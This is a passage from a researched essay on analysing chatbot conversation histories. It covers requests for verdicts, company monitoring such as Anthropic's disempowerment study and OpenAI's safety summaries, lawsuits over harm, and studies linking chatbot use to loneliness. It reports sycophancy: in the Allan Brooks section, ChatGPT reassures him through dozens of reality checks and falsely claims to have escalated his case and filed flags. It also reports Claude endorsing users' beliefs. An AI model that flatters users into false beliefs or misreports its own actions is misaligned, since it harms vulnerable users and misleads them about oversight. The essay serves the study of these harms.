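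Other evidence makes it likely that part of the gap is real. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies of 2,691 people who could use AI for simple tasks such as arithmetic and spell-checking. On average, participants underestimated how much they used it. Sehgal and colleagues' paid study participants likewise reported far less ChatGPT use than was recorded in logs donated by similar workers.

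### How people reacted

Most participants (92%) agreed that the charts accurately reflected their AI use. In open-ended answers, 51 of 52 accepted the analysis as accurate and 35 expressed surprise. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Another felt "a little gross".

The person who saw 66% may have misunderstood it, because the chart included only personal questions, divided into two kinds. Across all participants, only 13% of recent messages were oracle-style. A usage report that gave both percentages would be less alarming and easier to interpret.

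Nearly everyone's acceptance of the analysis is weak evidence that it was right. Forty of these 52 people had just misidentified their own most common role, so they were poorly placed to check a chart covering thousands of messages. They could see from the examples on the screen that a label was plausible, but not how many other messages the judge had mislabelled. Cheng and colleagues also mention an earlier system that made inferences about its users, who found it useful for self-reflection whether or not the inferences were correct.

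A stronger test would have participants label a random sample of their own messages before seeing any charts. Researchers could also get participants' consent to possibly being shown altered percentages, show these to some of them, and count how many object.

The survey asked participants to describe one change they would make, and 19 of 52 said they would make fewer oracle-style requests. Sixteen of these wanted to change how they make decisions, for example by trusting their instincts more, and three wanted to change how they prompt the chatbot. Another six planned to disclose less, seven wanted to use AI more and six wanted no change. The figure of 19 may overstate how many would have decided to change unprompted, because the question invited people to name a change and "Help me work it out myself" sounds more admirable than "Tell me what to think or do".

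Participants were also less troubled than the most striking quotations suggest. When asked about their overall AI use, 25 said it was about right, 23 said it was more than they would like, and four said it was less than they would like.

A person can ask the assistant for a decision without depending on it. Someone who asks for an exercise plan to save half an hour and someone who can no longer choose dinner without asking are both making Decision-maker requests. One participant described handing over decisions during stressful periods and making them again when life calmed down, which would appear on a chart as a temporary rise. Cheng and colleagues didn't record whether people followed the answers, and they don't judge which questions are reasonable to hand over.

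### The assistant's share of the responsibility

People seem to ask for verdicts partly because they believe they are talking to a machine. In a preregistered experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss an undecided personal matter, such as whether to ask for a raise, with a language model described as either an AI or another participant. People who believed they were talking to an AI made oracle-style requests in 20.0% of their messages, compared with 11.1% in the other group.

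The comparison is imperfect because the models pretending to be human also wrote differently. The gap already appeared in people's second message, after a single reply (16.9% against 7.9%), but that reply could have influenced them.

People who made at least one oracle-style request shifted further on their decision during the conversation than those who made none. They may have deferred to the answer, but it is equally possible that people who were more torn to begin with were more likely both to ask for a verdict and to change their minds.

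The assistant's manner also has a small effect. In the three-week trial that Cheng and colleagues reanalysed, the share of oracle-style requests was about one percentage point higher with both the flattering and the challenging chatbot than with the balanced one. Participants sent about 94 messages each, so this is roughly one extra request per person over the three weeks.

The rate didn't grow significantly faster in any group than in the others (p = 0.99), so the trial doesn't show that flattery makes people ask for verdicts increasingly often, though it may affect which kinds they ask for. Interpreter requests seemed to account for the rise with the flattering chatbot, while Evaluator requests increased with the challenging one, perhaps because it repeatedly raised questions of right and wrong.

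A user who wants fewer verdicts can ask the assistant to stop giving them. Telling a model that "The user wants to figure the matter out themselves" consistently reduced how many replies gave a verdict, whereas instructing models to think about the user's long-term goals in general did not.

People may not like replies that withhold a verdict. In a separate test, 198 people compared ordinary replies that gave a verdict with replies from models trained to avoid giving one. Those asked which they preferred chose the retrained models' replies 46% of the time. Those asked which would better help them reach their own interpretation chose them 53% of the time, which is not reliably different from half. Yet 22 of the 52 data donors had said they would rather have help reaching their own conclusion, and only six had leaned toward being told what to do. What people say they want from an assistant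 may differ from what they choose when they see both kinds of reply.

### Other tools for examining one's own chats

Some people want their conversation history analysed even when no researcher has suggested it. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of people who built their own supportive chatbots, three participants wanted to revisit and visualise old conversations to see how they had affected their wellbeing. One suggested a calendar showing each day's mood next to excerpts from the chats. This would add a record of how the person felt, which no export contains.

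In July 2026, Anthropic released a tool for reviewing past Claude use. According to Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026), the tool covers the past one, three, six or twelve months and occasionally shows a question, such as what the user wants to keep doing without Claude. Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) compares the tool to the screen-time reports on phones.

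According to Anthropic's *See your monthly recap*, the recap shows the user's busiest day, peak hour, number of conversations and main topics with percentages. These statistics don't include how often the user asks Claude to decide. The recap also comments on how the user works with Claude, including what they delegate, and recommends next steps such as creating a "skill" or a project. Those suggestions could make someone better at using Claude without helping them notice that they use it too much.

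The recap is even less suited to the man with the fluttering heart. It never gives counts or percentages for sensitive or distress-related topics. That could spare someone from seeing their worst month at the top of the page, but if his heart questions fell into that category, the recap would leave out the number he needs. It also excludes incognito chats and any conversation connected to a health app, and users who have turned off Claude's memory can't see it at all.

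Claude writes the summary, and Anthropic warns that the proportions and narrative may contain mistakes. Users can set quiet hours and break reminders alongside the recap, but eWeek's *Anthropic Reflect Links Claude Memory to a New AI Usage Recap* notes that neither stops them from using Claude.

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, found that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used it. The study doesn't establish whether the approach or the wellbeing came first, but it suggests that charts like those of Cheng and colleagues are more useful to show than a count of conversations.

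A good history tool would also make its labels easy to check. *OnGoal* (2025) describes an experimental chat interface that does this within a single conversation. It infers the user's goals, highlights the phrase each inference is based on and checks whether the replies address those goals. Clicking an entry on its timeline scrolls the chat to the relevant message. The same design would let Nadia click on "41 Decision-maker requests in June", read all 41 and remove those about dinner.

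### Would seeing the numbers change anything?

Cheng and colleagues recorded intentions immediately after people saw their charts and did not follow up later. Anthropic's announcement of its recap gives no figures on whether the recap changes how people use Claude.

People can benefit from changing how they use AI assistants. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness, and the difference remained two weeks after people went back to AI. But participants were told to stop, while a chart only gives people a reason to consider changing their use.

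Testing the chart would be fairly easy, because a later export would show how people used the assistant after seeing it. Researchers could collect histories from several hundred people, show a randomly chosen half their charts immediately and the other half three months later, then ask everyone for a second export. Comparing the two groups would separate the chart's effect from changes in the models or seasonal changes in what people worry about.

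The number of oracle-style requests would be a poor measure of success by itself. After seeing her chart, Nadia might replace "Should I resign?" with "What are my options?" and then do whatever the assistant lists first. Her count would fall, but the assistant would still be making the decision. She might also ask the same questions in another chatbot or a temporary chat, which the second export would miss. So the researchers would also need to ask her which decisions she made in those three months and how she reached them.

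## What AI companies measure and monitor in users' conversations

Nadia's charts cover one person, while AI companies hold the conversations of millions and can change how an assistant responds during a conversation. Anthropic has measured how often conversations with Claude put users' judgment at risk, and OpenAI has built systems to recognise ChatGPT users who may hurt themselves or others. Neither effort covers patterns that develop slowly, such as thirty questions about the same heart flutter.

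### Anthropic's count of risky conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They define disempowerment as the extent to which an assistant makes people's beliefs less accurate, leads them to make value judgments that aren't really theirs, or leads them to act against their own values.

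A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mostly measures disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation has one of these effects. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a doctor's position. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicine and shapes how the patient understands the illness, and so could disempower the patient, whether or not that ever happens.

The table shows the three kinds of potential, with the severe rates from the summary that Anthropic published.

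| Kind of potential | What it means | What counts as severe | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant may distort what the user believes | It confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves moral judgments to the assistant | The user does so systematically | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to the assistant | The user does so across many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

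The study also rated four "amplifying factors", which don't count as disempowerment but may make it more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, severe emotional attachment to Claude in 1 in 1,200, and severe dependency in 1 in 2,500. Severe "authority projection", where a user submits to Claude as a master or divine authority, appeared in 1 in 3,900. Disempowerment potential was generally more common when a factor was more severe.

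To produce these ratings, Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each scale. The researchers saw rates and Clio's descriptions of groups of conversations, not the conversations themselves.

More than 95% of Opus's ratings came within one level of a human's. That test is lenient, because a judge that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on the severe cases. Small errors also matter a great deal when severe ratings are so rare. The rate of one in 1,300 corresponds to about 1,140 conversations in the sample, and if Opus had wrongly rated just one conversation in 2,000 as severe, 750 of those 1,140 would be false alarms. Haiku's filter made the opposite error, discarding slightly more than a tenth of the conversations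 it should have kept.

The risk was highest in personal topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential (Anthropic's chart shows about 9.5%), as did roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. The overall average therefore understates the risk for someone who mainly discusses personal matters.

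Claude distorted reality mostly by agreeing with what users already believed, and less often by giving precise answers about things nobody could know. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt. In most of the groups that Clio described, the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

Sharma and colleagues also used Opus to look for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. These signs appeared for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. They regard these rates as lower bounds, since someone who regrets sending a message may never tell Claude.

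### Approval ratings and the rise over time

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down to study a longer period. Rating a conversation sends Anthropic its full text. Among the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around that time, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to them.

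One alternative explanation is that better models made fewer ordinary mistakes for people to complain about. Suppose 5 of 100 rated conversations are disempowering and 45 are complaints about mistakes. If the complaints fall to 20, the disempowering share rises from 5% to 6.7%, even though there are still five such conversations. The people who give ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal matters.

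Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than to the average rated conversation. Approval was below average when there were signs that a user had made an inauthentic judgment or acted against their values. But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still rated the conversations favourably. A company that relies on ratings to find harmful conversations will therefore tend to miss these users.

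Training an assistant on ratings could make its replies more disempowering. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a tool developers use in training to predict which reply people would like better. It sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher, even though it was trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

### Why single conversations are not enough

Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to analyzing each transcript separately, so they could not follow users across conversations or tell how many people the severe cases came from.

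This fits badly with some of the definitions. A user who hands over decisions "across domains" will rarely do so within one chat. That may be why action distortion is the rarest kind at the severe level but the most common at the moderate level, at about 1 in 113.

The man with the fluttering heart would not appear in these figures. Anthropic gives the example of a user who fears a rare disease because of generic symptoms. If Claude points out that many conditions share those symptoms and advises seeing a doctor, the reality distortion potential is "none". Each of the thirty good answers he received would probably get the same rating.

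Anthropic also concludes that disempowerment happens because people voluntarily give up their judgment and Claude goes along with it, rather than because Claude pushes them. In the conversations, users do ask for verdicts and scripts, but Claude's replies in earlier conversations may have taught them to ask.

Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards mainly examine individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. It suggests studying disempowerment user by user, which would mean linking conversations that its research methods currently keep separate.

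### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI began linking conversations for the narrower purpose of spotting safety risks. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry a warning sign from one conversation to another. Suppose that on Monday a user mentions wanting to hurt a neighbour, and on Thursday asks when people in the street usually leave for work. Thursday's question looks innocent unless ChatGPT has a note about Monday's conversation.

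OpenAI uses a model trained for safety reasoning to write a note when a conversation contains signs of a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or violence. Mental health experts advised the company on when to create notes, how much earlier context to include and how long to consider it. OpenAI says it keeps the notes only "for a limited time", but gives no number of days. ChatGPT uses the notes only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT may then try to calm the situation, refuse to give details or point the user toward something safer. The notes are separate from ChatGPT's ordinary memory and are not meant for personalisation.

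In OpenAI's own tests on difficult simulated cases, safe responses increased as follows.

| Type of test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, which OpenAI doesn't give. A 50% improvement in safe responses could mean a rise from 40% to 60% of dangerous cases, or from 60% to 90%. The first would still leave 40% of those cases with an unsafe reply, and the second 10%.

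OpenAI also rated the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note could affect replies in later conversations, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any way for users to read or correct the notes. People comparing everyday replies written with and without the notes showed no meaningful preference. That is reassuring about ordinary chats, but to measure the false-positive rate, OpenAI would have to count how many users get a note they shouldn't have.

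A user who calmly asked thirty questions about their heart would not trigger a note, because the system covers only suicide, self-harm and violence. The same design could also handle repeated requests for reassurance. A note such as "asked about palpitations on 14 days this month, no new symptoms reported" would let ChatGPT respond to the pattern instead of the latest question. Deciding when to write such a note would be harder than with suicide, because most people who ask about their health several times have good reasons to.

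OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults name one other adult as a contact, who has a week to accept. If automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case and decides whether to send a notice, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. The notice gives the general reason for concern but includes no chat text.

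### The million words of Allan Brooks

A case from a year earlier shows how much a company could have found in one person's history. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman, asked ChatGPT to explain pi. His lawyers' *Amended Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025) alleges that the first answer ended by offering a diagram. Over the following weeks, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered a new mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. The complaint attributes this to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

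Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the transcripts with Brooks's permission. He had publicly left the company that January, warning that AI labs were racing ahead without robust safety solutions (Fortune, 2025). *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes an episode of more than a million words.

Adler also tested ChatGPT's side of the conversation with some of the classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and published earlier that year. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers flagged more than 85% of the messages for "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% for affirming his uniqueness. The article doesn't give the number of messages tested.

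The result shows that OpenAI had tools that would have produced strong warnings about this history if someone had run them. It doesn't show that OpenAI received these warnings in May, because Adler applied the classifiers after the fact. Landymore notes that OpenAI hadn't said whether it was using the classifiers.

A reader can spot some warning signs in the transcripts without a classifier. Brooks's lawyers allege that he spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, or about 14 hours a day. They also allege that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times in four weeks and that ChatGPT reassured him every time. Once, when he asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional, ChatGPT answered "Not even remotely crazy." When he said that his brother suspected mania, ChatGPT argued at length that his brother was wrong.

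A detector that counts only repeats after an adequate answer would have missed these requests, because Brooks never got an adequate answer from ChatGPT. An auditor would also need to count repeated requests that received a false or flattering answer. Asking a second chatbot helps identify such answers. When Brooks described his discoveries to Google's Gemini, it put the chance that they were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)", which helped him stop believing in them.

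The log also contains false statements about monitoring. Once Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report itself. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for review, and later that it had submitted several critical flags. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a human review and can't see whether an automatic system has flagged anything. An assistant's statement in a chat history that it has reported something is therefore not evidence that anyone received a report.

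Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering his transcripts. The team's first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. A message like his is better evidence than any classifier score, and OpenAI could have acted on it without monitoring anyone.

The newer safeguards might not catch a similar case. Brooks believed he was saving the world, and nothing in his lawyers' account of those weeks suggests that he threatened himself or anyone else, so little would have triggered safety summaries or Trusted Contact. But OpenAI says that ChatGPT may suggest a break after long use, and at 14 hours a day Brooks would presumably have seen that suggestion many times.

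### What lawsuits allege about earlier warnings

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In the *First Amended Complaint*, his parents' lawyers at Edelson PC allege that OpenAI's own systems tracked his decline but never stopped it. They say he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, while messages with self-harm language increased tenfold.

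The tenfold increase came partly from his using ChatGPT more. If his chats increased about seven- or eightfold, from 40 a day to 300, the share of messages with self-harm language may have risen only modestly. The absolute number is still alarming, and a company shouldn't wait for the share to rise before acting on a danger this serious.

The lawyers also argue that OpenAI could have intervened. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they say in the complaint that the company could stop dangerous conversations and flag messages for human review, and that it used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

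To establish that OpenAI ignored a warning, the family would need a classifier's score and evidence showing whether it reached a person or system that could respond, what the threshold for a response was, and how long before the death the conversation history crossed that threshold. The user's export doesn't contain this evidence, but a court can order OpenAI to produce it.

The public sees only part of that record. OpenAI told PolitiFact that the suit quoted "selective portions" of the chats that needed more context, and that it had given the court the full transcripts under seal. In an update that December, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. Either side can pick quotations that help its case. Dated counts from the complete history, made with a codebook both sides accept, would be harder to slant.

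More such evidence may follow. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) listed Brooks's suit with several others in one coordinated proceeding.

### Why harm looks predictable afterwards

Adler wrote of the Brooks transcripts that "the concerning signs were there". They were, but Adler already knew the outcome. Such signs are harder for a company to interpret because many people with similar histories come to no harm.

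Suppose that 100 of a million users come to serious harm, and that 90 of them have a history in which ChatGPT agreed with nearly everything they wrote. Suppose also that 2% of the other users, about 20,000 people, have such a history. If a company flagged everyone with this kind of history as at risk, more than 99% of the people it flagged would not come to serious harm, even though the pattern would look like an obvious warning sign to someone who studied only the 90.

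Adler's percentages and the rates from the 19 people in the Stanford-led study need to be compared with rates among unharmed users of the same model. The many hours Brooks spent chatting and his repeated doubts about his own sanity are likely to be much rarer among ordinary users than agreement from the model, so they would probably make better warning signs, perhaps in combination.

Researchers could measure the effect of hindsight. They would take conversation histories from people who came to harm, cut each one off a week before the crisis, and mix them with histories from unharmed people who used the same model equally often. Reviewers who didn't know the outcomes would try to identify the people in danger. If they succeeded, the researchers could repeat the test with histories cut off two or four weeks earlier to find out how early reviewers can detect the danger.

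How often a company would have to check conversations also depends on how much warning a problem gives. Brooks's spiral lasted about three weeks, so a monthly review could have come after it was over. Chronic reassurance may take months to become visible, so daily checks would mostly produce false alarms.

### The case for and against company monitoring

A company can respond while there is still time to help, whereas an audit of a downloaded file usually comes too late. Anthropic's ratings data suggest that many users will not ask for help, because they like the conversations that put them at risk. People who don't use the assistant can also be at risk. In April 2026, a plaintiff identified as Jane Doe asked a San Francisco court to make OpenAI cut off one man's access to ChatGPT and check that he hadn't opened new accounts, according to the *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026).

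The objection to this monitoring is that people write to chatbots as if nobody were reading. In a 2025 post about safety measures, OpenAI disclosed that staff review some conversations and may pass them to the police. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* treated the review as the main news in that post. Someone who knows that mentioning suicide could get a stranger involved may stop mentioning it to the chatbot, and may not tell anyone else either.

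How serious a wrong flag is depends on what the company does with it. The table is based on OpenAI's May announcements and *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which describes how the company handles threats of violence.

| Response | Who examines the case | Who finds out | Cost of a wrong flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety summary | A model | No outside person | Needlessly cautious replies |
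| Trusted Contact | Trained reviewers | A person the user chose | Embarrassment and a worried friend |
| Account ban | Trained reviewers | The user | Loss of the account, unless an appeal succeeds |
| Police referral | Reviewers, after a deeper investigation | The police | Police attention to an innocent person |

OpenAI's reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time before they act, and the company contacts the police only about an imminent and credible risk to others. According to AInauten's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats*, OpenAI's tools flagged the suspect's chats about gun violence, and the company considered telling the police but decided against it. The decision looks wrong in hindsight, but a rule loose enough to cover the suspect would also have led OpenAI to report others who wrote similar things and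 never hurt anyone, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many.

That secrecy is also a problem because the company that profits from the conversations decides which results to publish. OpenAI released figures in 2025 on how often troubling conversations occur, but Georgetown Law (2025) objected that the company didn't describe its method in detail or commit to regular updates. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, has warned that companies are more inclined to publish results "that reflect positively upon the company". Outside auditors could check how many flags were raised, what share reviewers upheld and how many appeals succeeded, all without reading anyone's chats.

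Stronger responses should require better evidence. A model can reasonably answer more carefully after a weak signal, but a call to the police needs much more. For a slow pattern with no immediate danger, such as the man's questions about his heart, there is no good reason to tell anyone but him. If he switched the feature on, the assistant could mention that he had asked the same thing on 14 days that month and ask whether the answers were still helping. The company would have to connect his conversations over several months, which an assistant with memory already does to personalise its replies.

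## Whether patterns in the logs go with harm to users

If ChatGPT told the man that he had asked about his heart on 14 days that month, he might reasonably ask whether asking so often was harming him. He can't find out from his history, because it contains the pattern but no separate measure of how he is. Researchers have to compare what people type into a chatbot with some other measure of their lives, such as a loneliness questionnaire. So far they have mostly studied companionship, flattery and the amount of use, so the evidence on reassurance, steering and requests for verdicts is indirect.

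### Three million ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab made the first large attempt. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 classifiers, each a prompt containing one question about a conversation for a language model to answer. Five broad classifiers detect signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and dependence on the chatbot. If a relevant one gives a positive result, narrower classifiers check for details, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. OpenAI ran the classifiers about 36 million times on more than three million conversations, and no person read the text.

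The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, a spoken version of ChatGPT, in late 2024. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Every classifier fired more often for the power users, sometimes more than twice as often. Yet most of the roughly 6,000 power users who mainly spoke English almost never triggered most of the classifiers. The emotional conversations came largely from the top tenth of these users, and a few people triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations, which a company would miss if it looked only at averages.

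OpenAI also surveyed users about how they saw ChatGPT and received 4,076 replies. The researchers could compare the replies with the classifier results for about 400 people. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations in which they expressed affection or sought support, so the classifiers detect something that people also report about themselves. But considering ChatGPT a friend isn't a harm, and most of the survey's 11 questions were about ChatGPT rather than the rest of users' lives.

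The researchers also followed power users over about three months and fitted a line to each person's results. For most people, the share of conversations that triggered a classifier stayed level or fell, while for a small group it rose. Some of the fall may not be due to ChatGPT, because users entered the group on an unusually heavy day and people tend to return to their normal behaviour after an extreme one. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether a rise came from the model or from something in the person's life.

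### What the 28-day trial randomised

To get closer to cause and effect, the same team asked people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 981 who finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type or use one of two voices, and to discuss a particular kind of subject. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes.

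| Comparison | Randomly assigned? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text, neutral voice or engaging voice | Yes | Tiny differences, or none, depending on the version of the paper |
| Personal, impersonal or free choice of subject | Yes | The same |
| More or fewer minutes a day | No | Heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable |
| Start and end of the month | No group went without a chatbot | People were slightly less lonely but also socialised less |

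The finding about heavy use therefore doesn't rest on random assignment. Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's starting scores, so the finding isn't explained just by heavier users being lonelier at the start. But someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well have talked to ChatGPT more and become lonelier because of the breakup. The starting score for dependence came from the end of the first week, so adjusting for it would also hide any change in dependence during that week.

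The study also had no very heavy users. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the most frequent user averaged about 28 minutes. Allan Brooks averaged about 14 hours a day, according to his lawyers. More than 60% of the 2,539 people the team recruited didn't complete the study. If people who found the chats upsetting were more likely to leave, the results would understate the harm.

The effects of the assigned conditions are even less certain. In the March 2025 version, people who spoke to the chatbot were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, by at most about a tenth of a point on scales of four or five points. But *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, another abstract for the same trial, reports no significant effects from the conditions. With only about 330 people using each version of the chatbot, differences that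 small are hard to tell from chance. The safer conclusion is that neither the mode of conversation (voice or text) nor the topic made a detectable difference.

### When the loneliness comes first

A link between chatbot use and loneliness can arise even if chatbots have no effect on anyone. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users are lonely for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Half of them use a chatbot heavily because they have nobody else to talk to, and a tenth of the other 800 users also use one heavily. Then 100 of the 180 heavy users (56%) are lonely, compared with 100 of the 820 light users (12%), so loneliness is more than four times as common among heavy users.

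This is reverse causation, and it applies to anxiety too. If the man's father has a heart attack, the man may become more anxious and ask more questions about his own heart. An auditor would find that his questions and his anxiety rose together, whether the assistant's answers increased his anxiety, reduced it or had no effect.

*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, a study of Character.AI users, has this problem. It combines surveys of 1,131 American users with chats donated by 237 of them. People who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being, and the result was similar across different ways of identifying such use. The coefficient was −0.48 for people who named companionship as their main purpose and −0.32 for those who described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Users whose donated chats included a larger share of companionship conversations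 also had lower well-being (−0.27, 95% confidence interval −0.46 to −0.09).

That last result is the closest of the three to an audit, because it comes from what people typed. The chats can show things that a survey question misses. Only 11.8% of users gave companionship as their main purpose, but 51% used companionship words when they described the relationship. How common companionship was in the chats themselves is less clear. The paper reports that 92.9% of donors had at least one companionship conversation, but that only 47.8% of donors with another main purpose did. Both figures can be right only if at least 86% of donors used chatbots mainly for companionship, which is hard to believe when so few of the surveyed users did.

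The researchers measured chatbot use and well-being only once, so they can't say which came first. They acknowledge that people with lower well-being may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. Users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main purpose. The title of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* suggests a causal effect that a single survey can't establish.

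Intense use went with higher well-being in this study, the opposite of what Fang and colleagues found for minutes of use. One reason may be that the intensity scale included not only time spent, but also how proud people were of using chatbots and how many chatbots they felt at ease with. When the researchers analysed the donors' chats, the positive link disappeared. An auditor therefore can't treat long hours of use in someone's history as a sign of harm without knowing what the person used the assistant for.

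### Following people for a year

Surveying the same people repeatedly can show which change came first. Folk and Dunn surveyed about 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), they tested whether turning to AI for companionship predicted later loneliness and whether loneliness predicted later turning to AI. The results depended on how they measured loneliness.

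People who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a change in connection. The broader measure is probably more reliable, which favours the view that loneliness leads to chatbot use. But it is also more stable, so it could miss a temporary rise in loneliness that a single question about feelings would detect. The effect could also run both ways, since a person might turn to a chatbot because she is lonely and then become lonelier because she sees less of her friends.

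*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) linked continued use to lower well-being among Character.AI users, but the evidence is limited. The researchers surveyed 1,182 people between September 2024 and September 2025, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. How intensely people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their later well-being, after accounting for earlier well-being and current use (β = −0.03, p = 0.51). Companionship and personal disclosure did not directly predict it either.

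The link between intense chatbot use and lower well-being is indirect. People who used chatbots intensely at the start tended to do so a year later, and those who did so a year later had slightly lower well-being at that point. Multiplying the two links gives a very small effect of −0.03, meaning that someone whose early use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower by this route.

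The second link and the explanation involving human contact both compare answers from the same survey, so, like a study that asks people only once, they can't show what caused what. At the follow-up, people who used chatbots more spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Chatbots may have replaced friends, or depression may have led people to withdraw from friends, talk to chatbots more and report lower well-being.

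Nearly two thirds of the original participants didn't return, many because they had left the recruitment platform. Heavier users and happier people were less likely to come back. Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this statistically, but the correction can't account for anything they didn't measure. They also note that Character.AI may have changed its models during the study without the researchers' knowledge.

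The study gives an auditor one reason to look at how use changes over time. People who used chatbots intensely at the start were more likely to use them for companionship and to tell them personal things a year later, whatever their original purpose. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the number who described a companionable relationship rose from 173 at the start to 217 at the end.

### Trials that assign people to chat

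A trial that randomly assigns people to talk to a chatbot or not can rule out reverse causation. The largest so far involved more than 12,000 adults in France, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with any AI tool for 28 days (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*). They had published their *Pre-Analysis Plan* in January 2026, which makes it harder to pick the most striking results afterwards.

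Two smaller trials gave every participant a daily task. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* describes a trial in which students texted a supportive chatbot, texted a randomly chosen person or kept a journal. The table also includes the trial in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT users give up AI assistants.

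| Assigned to | Compared with | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A daily personal chat with an AI (France) | Carrying on as usual | 28 days | More loneliness, depressive feelings and isolation, and less satisfaction with life |
| A companion chatbot | Word games | 21 days | No significant effect on social health |
| A supportive chatbot | Texting a person, or keeping a journal | 2 weeks | Loneliness fell among those texting a person, but not with the chatbot |
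| No AI assistants | One day without them | 14 days | Slightly less loneliness |

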